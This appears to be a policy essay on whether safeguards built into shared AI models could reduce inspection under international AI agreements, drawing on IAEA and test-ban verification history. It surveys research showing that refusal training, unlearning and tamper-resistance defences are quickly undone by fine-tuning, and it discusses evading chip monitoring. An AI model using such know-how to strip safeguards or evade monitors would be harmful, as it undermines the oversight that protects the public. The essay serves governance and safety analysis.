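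Setting the time between checks to match the time needed to convert material for a weapon leaves little margin. A country that took low-enriched uranium just after an annual check, and needed nine months to convert it, could have finished three months before the next one. The goals for timely detection make more sense as a deterrent than as a guarantee that the world will have time to react, because a government planning a diversion can't count on such favorable timing.

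The IAEA also bases its conversion times on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the violator already has all the plants it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. Its estimate of 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium therefore applies to a country with an enrichment plant ready to run. In April 1946, the Manhattan Project scientists gave a similar estimate of "some months" for the same situation.

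As in 1946, the dilution is worth much more in a country without an enrichment plant, so inspectors have to do more than count fuel at the power station. If the country has a declared plant, they must check that it isn't enriching beyond the declared level, because the same kind of machine that makes reactor fuel can also make weapon material. If the country has declared no plant, they must look for a hidden one.

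For a long time the IAEA concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared to it. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some countries in the early 1990s, the agency started a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where a country has accepted it, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear work anywhere in the country, as it first did in 1999. The agency may then inspect some of that country's declared facilities less than it otherwise would, and the text quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center also allows longer detection times in such countries.

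In this trade, a government lets inspectors ask about the whole country in exchange for fewer routine visits to its power stations. Whether that is less intrusive depends on which the government minds more. An electricity company would probably welcome the change, but a secretive defence ministry might not.

In the same foreword, Heinonen calls finding hidden plants the agency's Achilles heel and cites the Al Kibar reactor in Syria and the Fordow enrichment plant in Iran. In both cases, the outside world relied heavily on intelligence from individual governments. If inspectors miss a plant like Fordow, the country could turn its low-enriched uranium into a bomb within months, while others may assume it would take years.

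Denatured fuel also stops qualifying for lighter inspection once it has been in the reactor and contains plutonium. The IAEA then treats that plutonium as direct-use material with a conversion time of one to three months. A power station that runs on well-denatured fuel therefore still needs inspectors, mostly because of the plutonium it produces.

Even so, low-enriched uranium comes closer than anything else in nuclear history to what the 1946 consultants wanted. Dilution reduces the need for inspections at the power station, but the harder job of keeping track of enrichment remains.

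### Sealed instruments and the test ban

Negotiators at the test-ban talks tried a different technical fix, seismic stations. These may allow other countries to detect a violation without sending anyone to the site, but they don't make a violation harder to carry out, as denaturing does.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began exploring a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, when their experts met in Geneva to discuss how to detect violations. The experts thought they could detect explosions in the air and under water fairly easily. Underground explosions were harder to identify because the main evidence is a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many natural tremors. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 staffed posts on land, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as large as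 a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which numbered 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one.

New American data soon made the task look much harder. In early 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. Another American scientist worked out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A White House panel responded in March with a list of improvements, including unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the panel thought these could identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton.

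The idea came up again in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between Eastern and Western scientists. Three Americans and three Soviets there proposed automatic stations with sealed recording equipment, which soon became known as "black boxes". Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, credited two British scientists with the idea, while Kennedy understood it to be a Soviet proposal. Kennedy also noted that none of the Americans who signed it was a seismologist.

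The scheme appealed to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, who called it "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three stations in the earthquake zones of each nuclear power, with others near their borders. When the multilateral talks resumed in November, the Soviet delegation proposed that automatic stations replace both the staffed posts and on-site inspection. Kennedy had already replied, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the stations might help, but that many more than two or three would be needed, along with a modest number of inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said much the same in Parliament (Hansard, 1962).

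In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, started from an estimate of 75 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4, which analysts at the time equated with about 2 kilotons. A hundred well-placed unmanned stations might cut that number to about 20, a figure Wiesner called simply a best guess. Six or ten stations might achieve half the improvement, leaving roughly 47. More stations would not help with the last 20, because these would be natural events that looked just like explosions.

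The stations would also need inspecting. Wiesner thought engineers could almost certainly make the devices tamper-proof, but whoever installed a station could set it up so that an explosion would look like an earthquake. Inspecting the installation and upkeep of all 100 stations might require more access to the Soviet Union than the inspections the stations were supposed to replace.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the stations, though. If the Soviets had rigged one station in ten, and inspectors visited ten at random in a year, the chance of finding at least one rigged station would be about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Wiesner put it at two chances in three. Inspectors would visit fixed sites that the Soviets had picked, whereas an ordinary inspection could send foreigners into 200 to 500 square kilometres of countryside that nobody could identify in advance. A government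 worried about spies may well find ten station visits easier to accept than ten ordinary inspections. Wiesner still advised against proposing the stations, but favoured accepting them if the Soviets allowed inspection of the equipment. He could not imagine fewer than three on-site inspections a year being reasonable, whatever instruments were used.

By then the dispute was over the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three, an offer it later withdrew. In late 1962 the United States lowered its figure to between eight and ten. The Soviets returned to two or three, apparently believing this would settle the matter. Khrushchev thought the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean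 recalled that it was the Soviet deputy foreign minister who had asked about two or three.

The two sides also disagreed about the stations. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) complained that the three sites offered were outside the most active earthquake zones, so stations there would help detect tremors but do little to identify their cause. He also wanted American or international observers to visit periodically with portable seismometers to check the readings. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but wrote that inspection was unnecessary and that he was conceding two or three inspections a year only for the sake of an agreement.

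American and Soviet officials met ten times in January 1963, with the British joining partway through. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes how they exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise until the Soviet side ended the talks on January 31. The Americans thought seven automatic stations might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three. In April, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to Khrushchev that the West had reduced its demand to seven inspections, while the Soviet figure was three, and that the difference over the stations was "fairly narrow". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work or in what order to settle the questions.

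Richards and Zavales judge that by the spring of 1963 a comprehensive ban lacked the votes it needed in the US Senate, even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections. The dispute over four inspections a year therefore probably does not fully explain why the ban failed. Still, the stations, together with better earthquake data, gave Washington a technical reason to ask for fewer inspections and gave Moscow something to accept other than foreign inspectors.

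In July 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and quickly agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty's five short articles do not mention verification, because each side expected to detect violations with its own equipment from outside the other's territory. Technical means replaced inspectors completely, which was possible because the negotiators had limited the ban to tests those means could detect.

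Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons. The technical fears behind the demand for inspectors turned out to be exaggerated. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that they would confuse almost no earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China with a 5-kiloton explosion, where Romney had predicted hundreds. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, without the global network that the experts had proposed.

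## The argument for substitution and what it assumes

People who want built-in safeguards in an AI agreement may be claiming that the safeguards would replace inspection, reduce it, or add some protection while inspection stays as it was. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and the nuclear record has an example of each.

### Replace, reduce or add

A built-in safeguard replaces inspection if the parties can stop checking once it is in place. The IAEA, for example, can end its safeguards on nuclear material that an operator has used up, diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or put into a form from which nobody could practicably recover it. Even then, a country with an Additional Protocol must tell the agency where it keeps certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and whether it processes them further.

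Reduction means that the parties still check, but less often, in fewer places or with less access, as with low-enriched uranium in nuclear agreements. A safeguard merely adds protection if it makes a violation harder, but not by enough for the parties to inspect less. For example, the isotopes in power-station plutonium make it a worse bomb material, but the IAEA still inspects it.

The National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) explains that nuclear engineers call technical obstacles to bomb-making "intrinsic" barriers and call treaties and inspection "extrinsic" barriers. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project*, a 2021 guide for countries assessing their own nuclear industries, repeats the agency's principle that both kinds are essential and "neither can be considered sufficient by itself". So the agency may stop inspecting a particular batch of waste, but it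 will keep inspecting a country even if the country's reactors are hard to misuse.

Some proposals for AI come close to claiming that technical safeguards could replace inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that mutual verification by current means would require enough transparency to compromise national security. It proposes putting a device on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. But somebody has to confirm that the device is there and that nobody has tampered with it, which would presumably take inspections, as Baker pointed out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The device would therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed without replacing it entirely.

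The claim that a technical safeguard adds protection is easy to defend, but added protection does not address a government's objection to inspectors. The claim worth testing is therefore that safeguards can reduce the need for inspection.

### The four premises

The argument for reduction runs as follows:

1. Developers can take the dangerous capability out of a shared model, or block it, and it stays out long enough.
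2. The other parties can confirm this with less access than the inspection it would spare them.
3. No party can get the same capability elsewhere without the others noticing.
4. Relying on the safeguard does not weaken the institutions that would catch its failure.

If all four hold, the parties can inspect less without being less safe. If any fails, the safeguard may still add protection, but it doesn't justify cutting inspections.

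AI researchers pay the most attention to the premise about durability, which was in doubt when Scher and Thiergart surveyed the field in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They judged the techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model insufficient, and thought the task might prove intractable for advanced models, whose dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge.

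Confirmation matters because a safeguard can move the intrusion elsewhere without reducing it, as Wiesner feared the sealed test-ban stations would. A supplier that had to open its training records to prove a model was safe might gain little from the safeguard.

Technical work on the shared model can do least to secure the premise about other sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. This requires ensuring that monitored data centres comply, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that chips already hidden are found. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become unworkable as the computing capacity needed for a violation falls. Even a perfect safeguard in a shared model would not make hidden chips easier to find.

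The premise about institutions concerns what happens over time. Baker recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections. Governments could strengthen the system fairly quickly afterwards because the IAEA already had trained inspectors and legal powers. Parties that had trusted a built-in safeguard instead of using inspectors would have to create all of this after the safeguard failed.

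### How long is long enough

How long the capability must stay out depends on how fast the other parties would notice its return and do something about it. In the worst case, the violator starts work just after the inspectors leave. Let I be the interval between inspections, and R the time that the other parties need to detect the violation once inspectors return, agree on what it means and respond. Let U be the undoing time, and B the time the violator then needs to build a usable capability, which might mean assembling chips, training the model further or doing laboratory work that the model has planned. The others act in time if

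I + R < U + B

or, put as a limit on the interval, I < U + B − R.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that detection and response take two months. The longest safe interval is then just under the following:

| Undoing time | If building takes four months | If building takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 months | No interval is short enough |
| Three hours | 2 months and 3 hours | No interval is short enough |
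| One year | 14 months | 11 months |

If a violator needs four months to build, a safeguard that lasts a year reduces the inspections needed from at least six a year to less than one, but a safeguard that lasts three hours only lets inspectors arrive three hours later. If building takes only a month, the year-long safeguard matters even more, because without it the violator would finish before the other parties could respond, even if they noticed immediately.

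Four months is a plausible building time for a party that has to start with a data centre. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest build-out of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months. A recipient that already has the chips to run a shared model may need almost no building time, so the safeguard would have to provide nearly all the delay.

Two months may be optimistic for detection and response. Thomas Cochran argued in a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center that the IAEA's detection goals for bomb-ready material leave too little time for its staff to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. There is no reason to expect a new AI agency to be faster.

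The formula also overstates the delay the safeguard provides in several ways. It adds U and B, which is right only if the violator has to finish undoing the safeguard before it can start building. If it can do both at once, the delay is the longer of the two. With a year of undoing and four months of building, the delay is then 12 months instead of 16, and the permitted interval falls from 14 months to 10.

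The violator may also have a quicker route that avoids the safeguard. If it could secretly train an equivalent model in six months, the others would have to plan for six months, however long the safeguard takes to undo. Allowing two months for detection and response, the interval between inspections could be no longer than four months. If an unprotected model of similar ability is available to download, a safeguard that takes a year to undo gives the others no extra time.

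Inspections also have to be able to find the violation. A country that diverts nuclear fuel leaves a gap in its stores, but a country that copies a model still has the original. However often inspectors visited its site, they could find the declared copy intact and learn nothing about a second copy that engineers were altering elsewhere. They would need some sign that engineers were removing the safeguards or building something with the altered model.

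Finally, U has to be the shortest time in which any capable party could break the safeguard, and experiments tend not to measure that. If a team breaks it in a month, U is at most a month, and a better team may need a day. If every team fails, the safeguard may be strong or the teams may have missed a method that works. The parties need a guaranteed minimum for U. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which uses "recovery time" for much the same quantity, argues that one proposed way of guaranteeing a minimum does not work.

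### An interval that shrinks

An inspection schedule that is safe when the parties sign may not stay safe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied a similar timing condition for two rival countries that agree to pause AI development, with one about six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A secret project would go faster later in the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, even though the gap between their models stays the same.

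Suppose the parties had agreed to detect any violation within a year, which seemed adequate when they signed. If a follower started cheating a year later and was caught ten months after that, detection would have met the agreed limit, but the follower would already have been ahead of the leader for more than a month. The time needed to undo a safeguard probably shrinks in the same way, since computing gets cheaper and people publish better methods of attack.

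Gan also considers how to deter cheating, which takes less than preventing it. With the payoffs assumed in the model, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the follower's incentive to cheat, because a cheater that is caught ends up back in a race that is worse for it than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that regards one success as a catastrophe would want a much higher chance of catching it in time.

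Monitoring costs also limit how long an agreement lasts, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and in the example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. A built-in safeguard that made checking cheaper could therefore prolong an agreement even if it did not slow a violator. These numbers come from an invented scenario, and Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the loss of secrecy, which governments mind most. A safeguard that reduced that loss might help more than the model implies.

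### What the argument covers in each bargain

A safeguard in a shared model does not affect the models that recipients train themselves, so how far the argument for reducing inspection applies depends on the kind of agreement.

The argument for substitution fits best in a supply bargain. If the safeguard lasts, the supplier doesn't need to check as closely how the recipient uses the model. It still has to look for secret training, which the shared weights may even make easier, because a recipient can use them as a starting point or have the model produce training material for a new one.

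Proposals for bargains of this type often deal with secret training by controlling something other than the training itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI widely while members withheld essential inputs such as advanced chips from non-members. Another, "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent under agreed norms of use. Hatz finds that some authors moved towards agreements with less invasive monitoring partly because verification looked so difficult. That response is understandable, but it does not show that less invasive monitoring would be enough.

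Under a mutual limit, the safeguard would be in the chips, so the undoing time would be the time needed to defeat a chip's restrictions. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them. A chip that could reliably report or block a forbidden training run would therefore do something that an inspector walking through the building cannot.

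The timing condition hardly applies to a release rule. Nobody was going to inspect the homes and offices of everyone who downloads a model, so the safeguard has no inspections of users to reduce. It delays misuse until somebody removes it and posts the altered weights, after which the undoing time is zero for everybody else. The delay could still be valuable if it gave governments time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model could exploit.

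### Governments and criminals

A safeguard that would not slow a government down may still stop a criminal. If a specialist can remove it in three hours, someone without access to a specialist may well be unable to remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

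A weak safeguard can still be worth having in a supply bargain. A supplier may trust the recipient government but worry that a thief or a disgruntled official will pass the weights to terrorists. The recipient then shares the supplier's interest in keeping the safeguard in place. But the protection lasts only until a skilled person shares an unprotected copy, so it works better against isolated amateurs than against groups that can buy or download other people's work.

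None of this justifies inspecting the recipient government less if the supplier does not trust it. Scher and Thiergart assume that violators are states willing to spend billions of dollars on an AI project and possibly billions more on evading verification. Against such states, they want measures that make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. They add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination. A supplier could reasonably count a three-hour safeguard as a precaution against theft and ignore it when setting the inspection schedule.

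### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access "can often substitute" for technology that is not ready, which reverses the usual argument that technology can replace intrusive access. Their main example is keeping track of AI chips. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away. In November 2024, chips that could report their own location securely enough to satisfy a suspicious government were at least two years away. They estimated that fitting a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and deploying them widely would take two to five.

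If they are right, an agreement can begin before the technology is ready. The parties could start with intrusive inspection and withdraw inspectors from particular tasks as devices are shown to be able to do them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar arrangement, in which inspectors at first have continuous access to the chips and a data centre can be shut down as a last resort. More reliable technical checks would reduce the inspectors' work and allow permitted computing to continue, which should make the arrangement easier for governments to accept.

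The history of nuclear verification also supports starting with inspection. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system first, with legal powers that let the parties close the gaps quickly once they are willing. If the parties relied on a built-in safeguard first and it failed, they would have to negotiate access just when they had most reason to suspect each other.

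Inspection should come into use first, but work on the technology needs to start at the same time or earlier. Scher and Thiergart list the projects that need an early start because they could not be finished quickly even with strong political will. These include secure devices for chips, a data centre that rival states both trust, and protection of model weights against theft. The list also includes tracking existing chips, which is more institutional work than engineering.

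The weakness of this plan is that it requires the most from governments at the beginning. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but worldwide. Built-in safeguards appeal largely because governments might lack that will. Inspectors who could do the job are no help if a state currently refuses to admit them.

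Access can also replace a safeguard more effectively for some technologies than for others. Inspectors can count chips because chips stay in buildings, but they cannot track the copies of a shared model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely watched places, which amounts to not sharing them. A supplier that doubted its safeguard could keep the weights in a data centre on the recipient's territory, guarded by both governments, and hand them over only once the safeguard had withstood serious attack.

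## How well a model's built-in safeguards last

The first premise of the argument for substitution is that developers can remove or block a dangerous capability in a shared model for long enough. Diluting uranium makes it unusable in a bomb but still usable as fuel. But in an AI model, the same weights produce both useful and dangerous answers, so developers have to separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones and then make it hard to restore.

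### Narrow knowledge and general skill

Some dangerous capabilities depend mostly on specialised knowledge. Certain kinds of harmful work in biology, for example, require facts that appear in a small share of the world's documents and that most users never ask about. A model without those facts could still draft a contract or explain photosynthesis. Other dangerous capabilities are general skills. The skill that lets a model find flaws for a program's owner to repair also lets it find them for an intruder, and removing that skill would make the model a worse programming assistant.

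Leaving a whole scientific or engineering field out of a model's training data seems to give fairly durable protection, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Leaving out toxic text or a niche topic within a science does not seem to. The paper treats hacking as an open question because the skills of attack and defence are so closely intertwined.

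*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers a hypothesis for why removing documents from the training data may work better for scientific knowledge than for harmful behavior. A scientific fact is precise, and a model learns it from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anything. The hypothesis fits the results so far.

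The failure with niche topics is a problem for an agreement, because negotiators would want to remove as little as possible. Models can learn a lot from little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. In their experiments, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because the small models they could afford to train were too weak to show any dangerous capability. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and about the same on other subjects. The loss in biology seems tolerable, but it might not be for a country that wants a shared model for vaccine research.

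There is less evidence on removing general skills. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed from a model. They removed research papers on cybersecurity but left ordinary computer code in the training data. The resulting model was worse at predicting the text of such papers, but they did not test whether it was worse at breaking into a computer. They also concede that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. An agreement might therefore be able to require that a model lack some biological knowledge, but for cyberattacks it would probably have to rely on the model refusing to help.

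### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. In doing so, it learns grammar, chemistry and programming, whether or not the developer wants it to. In the second stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good replies. To train the model to refuse, the developer includes examples that pair a dangerous request with a refusal, and the training adjusts the model's weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to such requests.

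Refusal training leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the weights, so further fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Companies that host their own models add separate filters that screen requests and answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without those filters.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far of how well models' refusals survive tampering. It subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds imitated innocent fine-tuning by an ordinary user, and the rest were deliberate attacks. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging. An automated judge then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

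The researchers counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. This condition matters because a damaged model can comply with any request and still give useless answers. When they dropped it, one model became very compliant, but its test score fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no extra defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Short trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. Even benign fine-tuning weakened refusals somewhat, so a hospital that teaches a shared model the format of its records may damage the safeguard by accident.

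TamperBench tests only whether a model still refuses, and a high score does not prove that the model's answers would help anyone cause a disaster. But the attackers in these trials were academics with ordinary equipment. If refusal training is the only safeguard in an agreement between governments, a government could undo it almost immediately.

### Unlearning and simulated attacks

Unlearning goes further than refusal training and is meant to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. In one common method, the developer feeds the model text on the forbidden subject and adjusts the weights until the model's internal activity on that text is close to random. At the same time, the developer feeds it harmless text and penalises any change in its internal activity on that text. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects the model's internal activity whenever the model processes harmful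 material.

Models trained to unlearn a subject do badly on tests of it, but they tend to relearn it quickly. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the unlearned model needed only about a thirteenth as much text as their best filtered model to catch up with an ordinary model. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking. Results like these suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it, although it can hide it well from someone who only asks the model questions.

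Developers can also train the safeguard against attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Ordinary safety training makes the model safe as it stands. TAR tries to make it safe after somebody has fine-tuned it to be harmful. In each round, the developer does the following:

1. Pick a simulated attack from a prepared set and run it on a copy of the model.
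2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy.
4. Check that the original still does its ordinary work, and correct it if not.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

E[ H(a(θ)) ] + λ · R(θ)

a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack a, H measures how harmful that model is, and E is the average over the prepared set of attacks. R measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and λ sets how much the developer cares about that loss. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), the hope is to move the model's weights to a region from which fine-tuning cannot easily recover harmful behaviour.

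The difficulty is in the average. TAR protects against attacks like those in the prepared set, whereas the timing condition depends on the fastest attack that any capable party can find. Models can also satisfy such an objective in disappointing ways. Under an earlier version of the objective, the developers of TAR saw models learn to resist the first few steps of a simulated attack and then give way. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

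TAR has performed poorly in outside tests. In TamperBench it lowered one model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, against 0.45 for the undefended version. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it damaged the model's fluency. Another method, SEAM, is designed so that fine-tuning a model to be more harmful also makes it less capable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that simple attacks work on both SEAM and TAR.

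Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to each of three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Careful tuning of the defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack, in the best case cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. But scores were at least 0.82 when the same tuned defences faced the full-strength version.

That difference helps explain why published claims have been unreliable. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attack the same defences, the best survive several hundred steps. A government reading the original papers would overestimate, by a factor of ten or more, how long it takes to undo a safeguard.

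### A limit on slowing retraining

A defence that avoids these failures may still be found. However, a theorem in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) rules out one large family of candidates, methods that work by making retraining slow, at least against a well-informed attacker.

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. If the slope of the error changes sharply as the weights move, a large step overshoots, so an attacker retraining the model has to take smaller steps and more of them. Even with the best method of this type, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of L, the sharpest curvature, and with plainer methods it can grow with L squared. A defender who raises L enough can make retraining impractically slow.

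Rosati and colleagues showed that a defender can do this without changing any of the model's answers. Their method, SpecDef, took under 15 seconds to apply to a model with 20 billion weights. With SpecDef at high enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning broke down in every attack configuration they tried, including those with more sophisticated training methods. SpecDef also outperformed the ten earlier defences they tested, all of which failed when the researchers varied the attack's ordinary settings.

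But they then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it using resources proportional to the size of the model. The defence increases certain numbers that describe how strongly each layer of the model stretches its input. If M is the largest of these, an attacker who uses a model about k times larger can reduce it to the k-th root of M. For example, if M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the size reduces it to 10. If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double k to reduce it to the same value as before.

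The theorem depends on some technical assumptions that common types of model roughly satisfy, and it does not cover attackers who train a new model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues still consider methods like SpecDef useful against accidental damage and casual misuse, but a state that wants to break an agreement can afford the expertise and a somewhat larger model.

### Leaving the material out of training

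If suppressing knowledge in a finished model is easier than removing it, an alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues, who included researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without documents on certain dangerous areas of biology.

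Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and passed any document with fewer than two, which was more than 90 per cent of the total. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

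The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on questions about the forbidden material, and in one format they scored no better than chance. These questions covered knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so the experiment measured only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, so an ordinary user could adapt the model without weakening the safeguard. Filtering is an advance on refusal training, and it is the closest thing in AI to denaturing because the developer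 changes the material itself.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and a filtered model answered well when it was given the relevant summary. Many AI systems can now search the web, so filtering may not keep public facts from them for long. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anybody who could find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model. But they would still have to understand it, and a capable model would help with that.

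They also added false information about the subject to the training data, on the theory that a model trained on falsehoods would be harder to correct than one with no knowledge of it. This made little difference and sometimes increased the models' knowledge of the subject.

Later work has cast doubt on how much of the measured resistance comes from the model's ignorance. When Rosati and colleagues retested the strictest Deep Ignorance model, it relearned the material more slowly than the other defended models but in far fewer than 10,000 steps, though they measured success differently. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that the filtered model's advantage can vanish or reverse depending on how the same model's weights are represented. Those runs were short and covered one family of models, so they do not show that filtering is useless.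 But nobody can yet use the original experiment to guarantee how long it would take to undo the safeguard.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that ten thousand steps is not very much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. In an August version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and his co-authors note that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

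The most careful estimate of the price comes from protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how a protein will behave. Their developers often release the weights openly. Some leave data on viruses out of the training as a precaution, but nobody had measured how long that precaution keeps working as the models grow.

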